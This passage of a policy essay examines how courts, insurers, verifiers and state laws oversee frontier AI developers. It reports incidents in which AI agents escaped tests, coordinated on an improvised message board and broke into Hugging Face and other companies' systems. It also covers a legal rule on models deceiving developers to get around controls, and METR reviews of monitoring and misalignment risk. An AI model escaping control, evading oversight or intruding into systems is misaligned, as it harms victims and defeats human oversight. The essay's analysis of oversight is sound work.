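Courts can force a developer to disclose information. In an American lawsuit, this happens during discovery, when each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its employees under oath. But somebody has to sue first, and judges often delay discovery until they have decided whether the claim can go ahead. In Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI, that decision came seven months after she sued. The judge usually signs a protective order, which lets only the people working on the case read confidential documents. Everyone else has to wait for public filings or a trial. State attorneys general can often demand documents before they sue, so they may learn things earlier than victims do.

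Insurers question developers before anything has gone wrong. Armilla, which insures AI risks, says it examines a system's design, its training data, how the client will use it and what controls the client has. A developer can refuse to answer and go without cover. Lying is riskier, because an insurer that finds out may be able to cancel the policy just when the developer needs it. Normally only the insurer, the broker and any other insurers that share the risk see the answers. Cyber insurers found from their own questionnaires that even honest answers can mislead.

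A verifier sees only what the developer agrees to show it, unless a law requires more. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, had widely varying access during 2026. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) could send the model tasks over the internet and received a little extra information from the company. METR tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

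METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study that began in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test models they used internally and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which private evidence METR published but could not edit its report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team. Akinai's Japanese-language *Anthropic's near-employee access for six METR evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the six evaluators' risk analysis.

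Before this arrangement began, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR was not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR also discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public, concluding in May 2026 that part of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. A legal right of access, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would make such criticism safer for whoever writes it.

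### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California and New York have passed laws that require developers to disclose some information publicly and some only to the state. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They may remove trade secrets from these documents, but must describe what they removed as far as they safely can and keep the full version for five years.

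Developers covered by California's law must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. These reports are exempt from the state's open-records law, but the office can share them with other parts of government. From 2027, it must also publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies. The law protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic dangers, which gives engineers some of the protection a professional body would offer.

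New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will also require large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That department already supervises insurance companies, so it could become one of the few places where officials see both developers' incident reports and claims made to insurers.

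Under both laws, the developer writes the plan, assesses its own risks and is the first to judge whether an event counts as an incident. Under SB 53's narrow definition, a model escaping its developer's control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without an injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's duty to report the break-in would have depended on whether the deception rule applied.

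### Why overseers can't simply share what they know

Trade secrecy is the most common obstacle. The law protects valuable business information only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer makes everyone who sees it promise not to share it. An insurer that learned about a weakness in one client's monitoring could not warn another client, even one using the same method. Safety is also a reason for secrecy, because publishing a better way to train models may speed up competitors.

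Legal privilege lets a company keep private what it tells its lawyers to get legal advice, and related rules protect much of what the lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. These protections don't cover the facts themselves, so a court can still ask an engineer what an agent did. But the most useful document after an accident is often the analysis of why the safeguards failed. If a lawyer commissioned that analysis, the company may lose the privilege by showing it to an insurer or a verifier. Victims could then demand it too, so careful lawyers will often advise against sharing it.

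Developers are understandably cautious about reporting accidents. Seven weeks after OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, eight states sued the company and cited the break-in. A safe harbour for accident reports would make developers less afraid to publish them, but victims would lose evidence if it stopped them from using the reports in court.

A confidential settlement ends discovery before a trial can make the evidence public. The families' lawyers in the Character.AI cases may have read internal documents that would help a medical board or an insurer, but a protective order would normally forbid them to disclose the contents. An insurer that helps pay for a settlement knows how much it cost, but its competitors can only estimate the amount.

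### Who learned what about the 2026 break-ins

The main events in the OpenAI case took place over three months. The dates inside the company come from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | A security alert came from agents in a test. The staff advised that the test need not stop |
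| 5 July | OpenAI's incident team | Agents had taken control of an internal server. The team shut it down, and security tests resumed two days later |
| 6 July | The supplier of the server's software | The software had a security flaw |
| 16 July | The public, from Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI, then Hugging Face | The agents probably belonged to OpenAI |
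| 21 July | The public, from OpenAI | Its models were responsible |
| 26 August | The public, from OpenAI and two outside research groups | There had been earlier warnings, and the agents had entered other companies' systems too |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had records of about 17,600 of their actions but could not tell whose agents they were. Its first statement described the model behind the attack as unknown, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI held the records that explained why the attack happened, but for a week neither company could connect the two sets of records. As Hugging Face learned more, it published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July and corrected a mistake about other companies' involvement three days later, according to *The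 OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

OpenAI writes that even the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another when staff shut down the server in July. This matters for any law whose reporting deadline runs from when a developer "discovers" an incident. If OpenAI discovered the problem on 26 May, a 15-day limit would have run out on 10 June, a month before the break-in. If it discovered the problem on 19 July, the limit would have run out on 3 August. The company had already made the incident public by then, so a duty to report would have prevented nothing.

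The June alert became public only with the August reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and a user's account on another, unnamed service. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own investigation the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outsiders' report far more revealing than OpenAI's, which he thought had mostly confirmed what people already knew and avoided questions about the company's decisions and safety culture. The outside investigators had OpenAI's cooperation, so the episode is good evidence that outsiders with access can add information, though in this case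 they did so only after the harm.

Preparing for outside review helped Anthropic uncover an incident. The company disclosed the first three break-ins on 30 July, after searching its test records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search had missed a set of records, which staff noticed in August while gathering material for METR. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records, had Claude read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic has told everyone affected, but it could not have told the victim of the January break-in until at least six months after it happened.

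The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, got its information sooner because it ran the test itself. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the institute's exercise, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published this on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. An overseer that runs its own tests does not have to ask for the records, but it may also cause an accident. The institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, which it no longer does by default.

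Legislators heard about Anthropic's incidents partly from Anthropic. The company wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Congress received the facts and the company's interpretation together, with no independent account to compare them against. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company later retreated from this letter. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

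### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's second risk report came out in August 2026 and covers February to July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's automated filters, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier and which changed its view of past chemical and biological risk. Outsiders could hardly have found this out themselves, but Anthropic redacted the version of the report it published.

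METR was allowed to read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. They used only that document and did not have the wider access that Anthropic was by then giving METR. Anthropic could veto the review or delete any part of it, but it deleted nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion after hearing the company's comments.

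Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The public version left out examples that made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An insurer that relied on the public version might therefore have charged too little, and a judge might have thought the monitoring better than it was.

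Two weeks later, METR published a closer study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had received test scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training, and had interviewed researchers, between 12 August and 29 October. It did not ask to try the unreleased models. Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the risk report. According to the public version, AI had made Anthropic's research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's best estimate was just under two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

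In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by July. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

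In October METR saw one document and published its review uncut, but in November it saw much more and had to leave out most of its best evidence. Other overseers would have to trust METR about the evidence it left out. A public regulator with the same access would have the advantage of being able to act on such evidence without publishing it, but courts and insurers still wouldn't learn of it unless the law let the regulator tell them.

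METR's confidence has also depended partly on public information. In March, METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less sure if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A model that a developer has not released has no such record.

### What insurers know about AI losses

Insurers have little claims history for AI, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. The available data mostly covers harms other than frontier accidents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which deepfakes (fake images, recordings or videos of real people) and copyright disputes were prominent, while businesses that deploy AI barely appeared. Deepfakes also made up 179 of the 346 cases that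 the AI Incident Database recorded in 2025, according to TechRound (2026). The database relies on reported cases, so the true number is probably higher.

Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) gives a much larger count of lawsuits, more than 700 over generative AI in the United States between 2020 and 2025. It describes a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the insurance firm Testudo, which put patent claims at 11.9 percent of the total and copyright claims at 11.2 percent. The two studies evidently count different things, so an insurer would find it hard to combine them. Neither is much help in estimating the chance that an agent will escape during training, because copyright suits reflect an unrelated risk.

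Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the government make insurers estimate losses that have not happened. The US Treasury has done this for terrorism since 2016. Each year, in what it calls a data call, its insurance office describes an imaginary attack in detail. Insurers then work out what they would pay for damaged property, lost business and disability claims, and how much the government would pay. In the 2026 version, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, led to estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

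Insurers have had to answer the Treasury's terrorism insurance survey since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90 percent respond. An outside firm collects the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues think an AI version of the survey could describe events such as a financial collapse or a biological attack. They expect underwriters, who are used to putting prices on damage, to restrain wild speculation. They accept that AI catastrophes might be global and that one disaster might set off others, which would make the damage much harder to estimate than that from a plane crash at a known address.

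Insurers could use a data call to estimate how much a catastrophe might cost, but they also need to know how likely it is. The expected annual loss from a $240 billion disaster is $240 million if the chance of it happening each year is 1 in 1,000, but only $2.4 million if the chance is 1 in 100,000. That chance depends on what developers are doing, which insurers can't learn from an imaginary scenario. The data call would still be cheap and useful, particularly for a court that adopted Weil's near-miss damages and had to estimate the size of a disaster.

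### Evidence that would settle the matter

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks most talk of verifying developers' safety claims is premature. She argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators who are too friendly to developers. Rival developers could also copy what works. She admits that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent complete openness.

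Experiments could settle some of the dispute. A developer that has found an incident but not yet announced it could give the raw records to an outside team without saying what they contain. If such teams usually found the problem, they could probably find others that the developer had missed. Two teams could also study the same records separately to show how much their conclusions depended on the evidence and how much on who was judging it. A comparable test for insurers would check whether the developers they charged most later had the most accidents, although it would take years and provide little evidence about catastrophes.

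Incident reports could show how long developers take to recognize an incident, if California and New York recorded both when a developer's staff first saw a warning and when the company decided it had an incident. Anthropic now has outside evaluators working almost as employees, so officials could compare its delays with those of developers that give evaluators less access. If the evaluators noticed warnings that staff had overlooked, the case for giving outsiders this access would be strong. If they saw the same warnings and were just as slow to understand them, more disclosure would not be enough, and overseers would first need better ways to interpret the information they already had.

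## Whether each authority has the right to act

An overseer that learns of a danger may have no right to act on it. People who want to sue need standing, and licensing boards, insurers and verifiers need some recognised power over the developer.

### What federal courts require

American federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has a personal stake in it. That person must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. They must also show that the defendant probably caused the injury and that a court order would likely remedy it.

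The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) applied this rule to the risk of future harm. TransUnion, a credit agency, sold reports that flagged anyone whose name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car salesman refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of the flag. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with flags in their files, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

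The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 class members could claim damages over the flags in their credit files, because TransUnion had sent only those members' reports to other businesses. The majority compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a drawer. Those 6,332 people argued that TransUnion might have sent their reports out at any time. The majority replied that a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver has no claim for damages if he never hits her.

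Someone at risk can still ask for an injunction, a court order to prevent the harm, if the risk is imminent and substantial enough. The majority left open whether the distress of knowing about a risk could itself count as an injury. But it required a concrete injury even where Congress has given people a right to sue, so Congress could not let just anyone sue a developer in federal court for running a dangerous test. Justice Elena Kagan objected that Congress is better placed than judges to decide what creates a risk of harm.

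State courts can set their own rules on standing. Justice Clarence Thomas warned in his dissent that TransUnion's victory might be hollow, because the same claims could go to state courts and the company could not move them to a federal one. Bennett (2021) notes that many states hear claims without proof of concrete injury. In an Ohio case that Public Justice describes, a property buyer sued a lender for being late in recording that the seller had paid off his mortgage. A federal court found that the buyer had no standing, but a state court later found that he did. Other states are stricter. Inside Class Actions (2025) reports that the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a clinic patient's lawsuit because nobody had misused the data that an intruder might have seen.

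### Three claimants after an escape

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's security test and breaks into another company that stores files for the public. It copies a database that includes one customer's driving licence number, but nobody uses the number. A citizen with no connection to either company reads about the break-in and fears that the next one will be much worse.

The storage company has standing because it had to pay engineers to repair its systems, but it may still lose. In negligence cases, American courts usually refuse compensation for purely economic loss, meaning lost money without an injury or damage to property. In 2019, for example, California's highest court ruled that businesses near a large gas leak could not recover the income they lost when residents moved away. The storage company would have a stronger case if the agent had destroyed files, though courts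 disagree about whether data counts as property. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets hacking victims sue for repair costs, but it covers intentional intrusions and rules out claims for negligently designed software, so a developer that never meant its agent to break in would have a good defence.

The customer's position resembles that of the claimants in *Christopher Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states. Hackers had taken nearly three million driving licence numbers from the insurer. Two of the four claimants had found their numbers on the dark web, where criminals trade data, and the court let them seek damages. According to the law firm Parker Poe (2025), the court held that hackers' possession of the data was not enough for standing, and that people could not create standing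 by spending time on precautions or worrying about what might happen. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reports that the insurer and the claimants later settled, so the ruling stands.

The federal appeals court in New York has been more generous. Akin Gump's *Second Circuit Weighs In on Article III Standing in Data Breach Lawsuits* explains that the court asks, among other things, whether the intruder was after the data and whether anyone has misused other people's data from the same theft. An agent that copied the database while looking for answers to its test might not count as being after the data.

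Even with standing, the customer would struggle to prove a loss. If someone later opened a bank account with his licence number, the developer could say that the number had leaked from another source. One claimant in the Fourth Circuit case blamed the theft for a rise in spam calls, but the stolen data had not included phone numbers.

The customer might instead sue the storage company for poor security. The company's terms of service may well require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and few people will pursue a small claim alone. If the customer also used the developer's chatbot, the developer might try to rely on an arbitration clause in its own terms, but the customer could answer that the break-in had nothing to do with his use of the chatbot.

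The citizen has almost no chance in federal court. A regulator should take a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe very seriously, but a judge would find the risk neither imminent nor particular to the citizen. A state court might be less strict about standing, but the citizen would still need to show that the developer had broken a duty he was entitled to enforce.

| Claimant | Federal court | State court | What could still defeat the claim |
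|---|---|---|---|
| The storage company | Has standing | Has standing | The rule on economic loss, or its own contract with the developer |
| The customer | No damages in the Fourth Circuit unless his number becomes public, but a better chance in New York | Depends on the state | No provable loss, another possible source of the leak, or an arbitration clause |
| The citizen | Almost certainly no standing | Possible in some states | No law that gives him a claim |

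This is a problem for Weil's near-miss damages, which would charge a developer for the wider risk it had taken. A court could add that charge only to a successful claim by someone the accident had harmed. If the rule on economic loss barred the storage company's claim, a jury would never consider the risk of catastrophe. A legislature that wanted near-miss damages would need to exempt break-ins by AI agents from that rule.

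### How much power a private body can hold

The other overseers don't have to prove an injury, but they still need a source of authority. BCS can expel a member, but the expelled member can still train models unless a statute reserves that work for licensed people. Insurers and verifiers have power only if the developer wants their cover or certificate, or the law requires it.

Legislators can grant a body the power it lacks, but the US Constitution limits how much they can give to a private one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this limit to two coal cases. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The court objected that private companies were regulating their own competitors. In 1940 the court upheld a law under which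 boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

The Supreme Court showed in 2025 that this supervision can be light. A private corporation helps the federal telecoms regulator work out how much phone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. Challengers complained that the regulator rubber-stamped the corporation's figures. The court held it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the regulator's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

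The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.* (2024) bears on the plan to oversee AI developers through an industry body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. Alpine, a brokerage firm, had raised an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. FINRA ordered it to stop charging unreasonable fees, later accused it of breaking the order more than 35,000 times, and began a fast-track procedure to expel it. Federal law requires nearly all brokers to belong to a body like FINRA, and FINRA is the only one, so expulsion would have closed the business.

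The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had a chance to review the decision. Under the fast-track procedure, an expulsion took effect at once. Alpine could have asked the SEC to suspend the expulsion, but the SEC sometimes takes weeks or months to answer such requests, and the court thought the firm might not survive that long. The court did not block lighter penalties, because FINRA can return a fine or lift an order if the SEC later disagrees.

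The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA is constitutional. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which has gone back to the trial court. Two other appeals courts disagree about a private authority that polices horse racing. The Fifth Circuit objected that the authority can investigate, fine and sue people without first asking the Federal Trade Commission. The Sixth Circuit thought the commission had enough control because the commission can review penalties and write rules to restrain the authority. In September 2026 both sides were waiting to hear whether the Supreme Court would take the cases.

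An AI body that expelled Anthropic would face much the same objection as FINRA did, since Anthropic sells little except AI. Google has other businesses and could more easily wait for a review. A body that delayed a single model would face a weaker objection than one that expelled a developer, because the developer could go on selling its older models. But a delay before a penalty takes effect can also do permanent harm, because if the developer publishes a model's weights while an agency is still reviewing the private body's objection, the agency can't take them back.

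### Frazier's answer

Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, argues in an article for the Cato Institute that Congress cannot simply copy FINRA, the private body that regulates brokers, for AI. He says the Constitution would require close government supervision to hold such a body accountable for its use of public power, but this supervision would bring the approvals, appeals and delays that supporters of a private body wanted to avoid. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, described its power over the stock exchanges as a shotgun behind the door, meaning a threat held in reserve. Frazier says Congress made that threat more immediate when it expanded the SEC's powers in 1975.

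He would divide the work according to how much force each task involves. Private organisations could do research, write standards, test models and carry out audits. Only a federal agency could fine a developer, make it hand over evidence, suspend a model or shut the developer out of the market, unless a private body made the decision and the agency promptly reviewed it before it took effect. Congress would set deadlines for these reviews and decide in advance whether a developer could release its model under temporary safeguards while appealing.

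Frazier would also replace the single industry body with several small ones, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum level of testing for all of them.

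This division of work is promising, and it is polycentric without leaving the use of force to private bodies. It is weakest in an accident like the one at Hugging Face. A cybersecurity body would understand the break-in, but the cause may be how the developer trained the agents, in which no existing agency specialises. Frazier admits that developers might also present a risk as belonging to whichever body was more lenient.

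The plan also needs competent agencies, and Frazier himself doubts that the government has the necessary skills. An agency without enough experts might approve whatever its private body recommended. Such approval might well be constitutional after the Supreme Court's telecoms ruling, but it would add little safety.

Some of the verification and licensing schemes would survive a legal challenge better than others. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers can only report to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to suspend work, so the bill follows Frazier's rule on that point. Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators write rules and collect fines, which in a federal scheme would need much closer supervision. Sharma's federal licensing board would be a public body, so a different rule applies. According to the Congressional Research Service, people who hold significant federal power must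 be appointed in ways that make them answerable to elected officials. The president could probably appoint engineers to her board, but the profession could not elect them.

### Federal attempts to override state law

State courts and officials can lose their right to act if Congress pre-empts state law, either by replacing state rules with federal ones or by forbidding the states to regulate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed freeze on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with a federal statute or the US Constitution.

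In 2026, attempts to override state laws moved back to Congress. The White House's March plan, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill would each override some of these laws.

Whether courts can act depends largely on whether a federal bill overrides only state regulations or also lawsuits under state law. Medicine provides an example of each. In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that a patient could not sue under state law over a catheter that burst inside him, because federal officials had approved the device and the statute barred conflicting state requirements. A year later it let a musician keep the damages she had won after losing an arm to an injected drug. The same agency had approved the drug's label, but the statute on drugs had no similar bar. If Congress wants both a federal AI regulator and working courts, it should state that the regulator's approval does not block claims for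 damages.

Federal officials may have less power than the administration has implied in its warnings to developers. Legal experts told Eastland that existing laws on cybersecurity and product liability may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm caused by AI agents. If Congress weakened state law without giving federal officials new powers, there might be no authority with a clear right to act.

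### Foreign developers and open models

An American court can usually hear a claim against a foreign developer only if the developer has directed some of its business at the place where the court sits. Even then, a victim who wins against a Chinese developer may be unable to collect, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. Open models are even harder to control, because anyone can download the weights, and the developer may have no contract with the people who run the model and no way to switch it off.

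Overseers can still act against users within their own country. A court can award damages against an American business that runs a Chinese model carelessly, the business's insurer can exclude the model from cover, and a medical board can discipline a doctor who relies on it. In these cases, the Cosmos Institute's plan to govern AI through the professions that use it works better than licensing the engineers, but it would do nothing about a criminal who runs the model at home.

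The EU can reach a little further, because its AI Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in Europe and does not exempt the most powerful open models. The European Commission could keep such a model out of ordinary European products, but it couldn't delete copies people had already downloaded.

### Who should be able to enforce the rules

Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and New York's will be $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour.

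| Remedy | Who can use it | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suit by an attorney general | A state official | As soon as the developer breaks the law, even if nobody is hurt | One office decides, and it may lack staff or political will |
| Private right of action | Anyone the statute allows to sue | After a violation | Federal courts still require a concrete injury |
| Whistleblower protection | An employee | After the company punishes her for speaking up | It doesn't give her the power to stop the work |
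| Mandatory insurance | An insurer that refuses cover | Before training or release | The insurer may prefer the premium |

Attorneys general are best placed to enforce disclosure rules, because a missing safety report rarely injures anyone in particular. The alternative is to let members of the public sue in state courts. California does this for products that lack warnings about dangerous chemicals, and a successful claimant keeps a quarter of the penalty. Critics complain that the reward attracts lawyers who look for trivial violations to settle. For AI, a state could let members of the public sue only if the attorney general had received a complaint and done nothing for several months. That would help if an attorney general was reluctant to challenge a big local employer, and it would lead to few private lawsuits as long as the attorney general acted on complaints.

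SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models may be the first to notice a danger but not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might protect her. Extending the special protection to all technical staff and contractors would add little burden and would give attorneys general more evidence.

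Mandatory insurance is the only remedy in the table that lets a private body stop a developer before it acts, so it may raise the same constitutional problem as FINRA. If federal law required every developer to buy cover from a single mutual insurer, as some versions of Trout's plan might in practice, the mutual could shut a developer out of the industry by refusing to cover it. The developer's competitors would own the mutual, which is close to what the Supreme Court objected to in the coal law in 1936. A court might well insist that a public agency review the refusal before it took effect. Under Weil's plan, the developer could apply to another insurer, so no single company could shut it out, but it could also keep applying until it found a lenient one.

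## Whether anyone can pay for the largest harms

Courts and insurers influence developers mostly through money, which works less well on a company that is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages it owes. The largest AI accidents could make even a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars judgment-proof.

### A $2 trillion accident

Suppose a developer has $400 billion in assets and a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage. On average, that risk costs society $2 billion a year. The developer can lose only its $400 billion, so its average loss is $400 million a year. A precaution that removes the risk would cost it $1 billion a year. Society would save $2 billion a year, but the developer would save only $400 million, so it won't take the precaution if it cares only about money.

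Now suppose the law requires the developer to carry $50 billion of liability insurance. An insurer that knew the odds would expect to pay out an average of $50 million a year and would charge about that much. The table compares this policy with one large enough to pay for everything the developer can't.

| | No insurance | $50 billion of cover | $1.6 trillion of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's average yearly cost without the precaution | $400 million | $450 million | $2 billion |
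| Does it take the $1 billion precaution? | No | No | Yes |
| Most that victims could collect | $400 billion | $450 billion | $2 trillion |

With the $50 billion policy, the developer would spend up to $450 million to remove the risk, instead of $400 million. The developer would need more than $600 billion of cover before the precaution was worth its cost. The same policy would have a proportionally much larger effect on a start-up with $5 billion in assets, raising its average cost from $5 million to $55 million.

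In practice, nobody knows the odds, and insurers charge extra for uncertainty. At the 6 to 10 percent of the limit that Trout expects for much smaller policies, $50 billion of cover would cost $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The developer would take the precaution if doing so reduced that price by more than $600 million. An insurer that had the odds right could offer a discount of only $50 million. So even a policy far too small to compensate the victims could make the developer careful, but only if the insurer charged much more than its true expected loss and could tell whether the developer had taken the precaution.

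Research on pollution supports the basic argument. Trout cites studies that found strong evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage, and evidence that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, being close to bankruptcy could also make a company take more care, because its victims cannot claim money it has already spent on safety. But this discounts safety spending only by about the chance of an accident, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

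Victims would probably collect less than the table suggests, because much of a developer's value lies in the profits investors expect it to make, and a disaster would wipe those out. The owners would still lose $400 billion, so they would have the same reason to be careful.

### The insurance market in 2026

No insurer sells $50 billion of liability cover for AI. Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI policies for other businesses cover at most $25 million to $50 million. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) hope for policies that cover billions of dollars by 2030, but they treat losses above $50 billion as almost uninsurable in the ordinary private market.

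Insurers can usually pay for one client's accident because most of their other clients don't have one in the same year. But three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of AI deployments, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also can't tell what a typical claim will cost. Air Canada paid 812 Canadian dollars over its chatbot's bad advice, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

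Many insurers are responding by excluding AI from their standard policies. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to do this. Allen counts over 60 insurers that have applied. W.R. Berkley's exclusion applies to any claim over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because someone accused it of using AI. Some insurers, including AIG, have obtained permission but say they have no current plans to use it. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through policies for general liability and professional mistakes.

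The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Frontier developers could not buy enough cover anyway, but their contracts shift losses to the same businesses. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a victim sues a small company over its AI agent, the company may therefore have no insurance and be unable to recover much from the developer.

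Allen proposes four remedies:

- a national database of AI incidents, with anonymous voluntary reports like those pilots make, and compulsory reports of severe accidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure
- a working group of state and federal officials to judge how broad the exclusions should be and make insurers declare whether each policy covers AI
- a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, which would pay only after the industry had paid its share
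- licences for independent verification organizations, with common standards for them to check against.

Fathom, which campaigns for such verifiers, sponsored Allen's research, so his support for them is not independent evidence. The database proposal is easier to trust because Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of insurance, want something similar.

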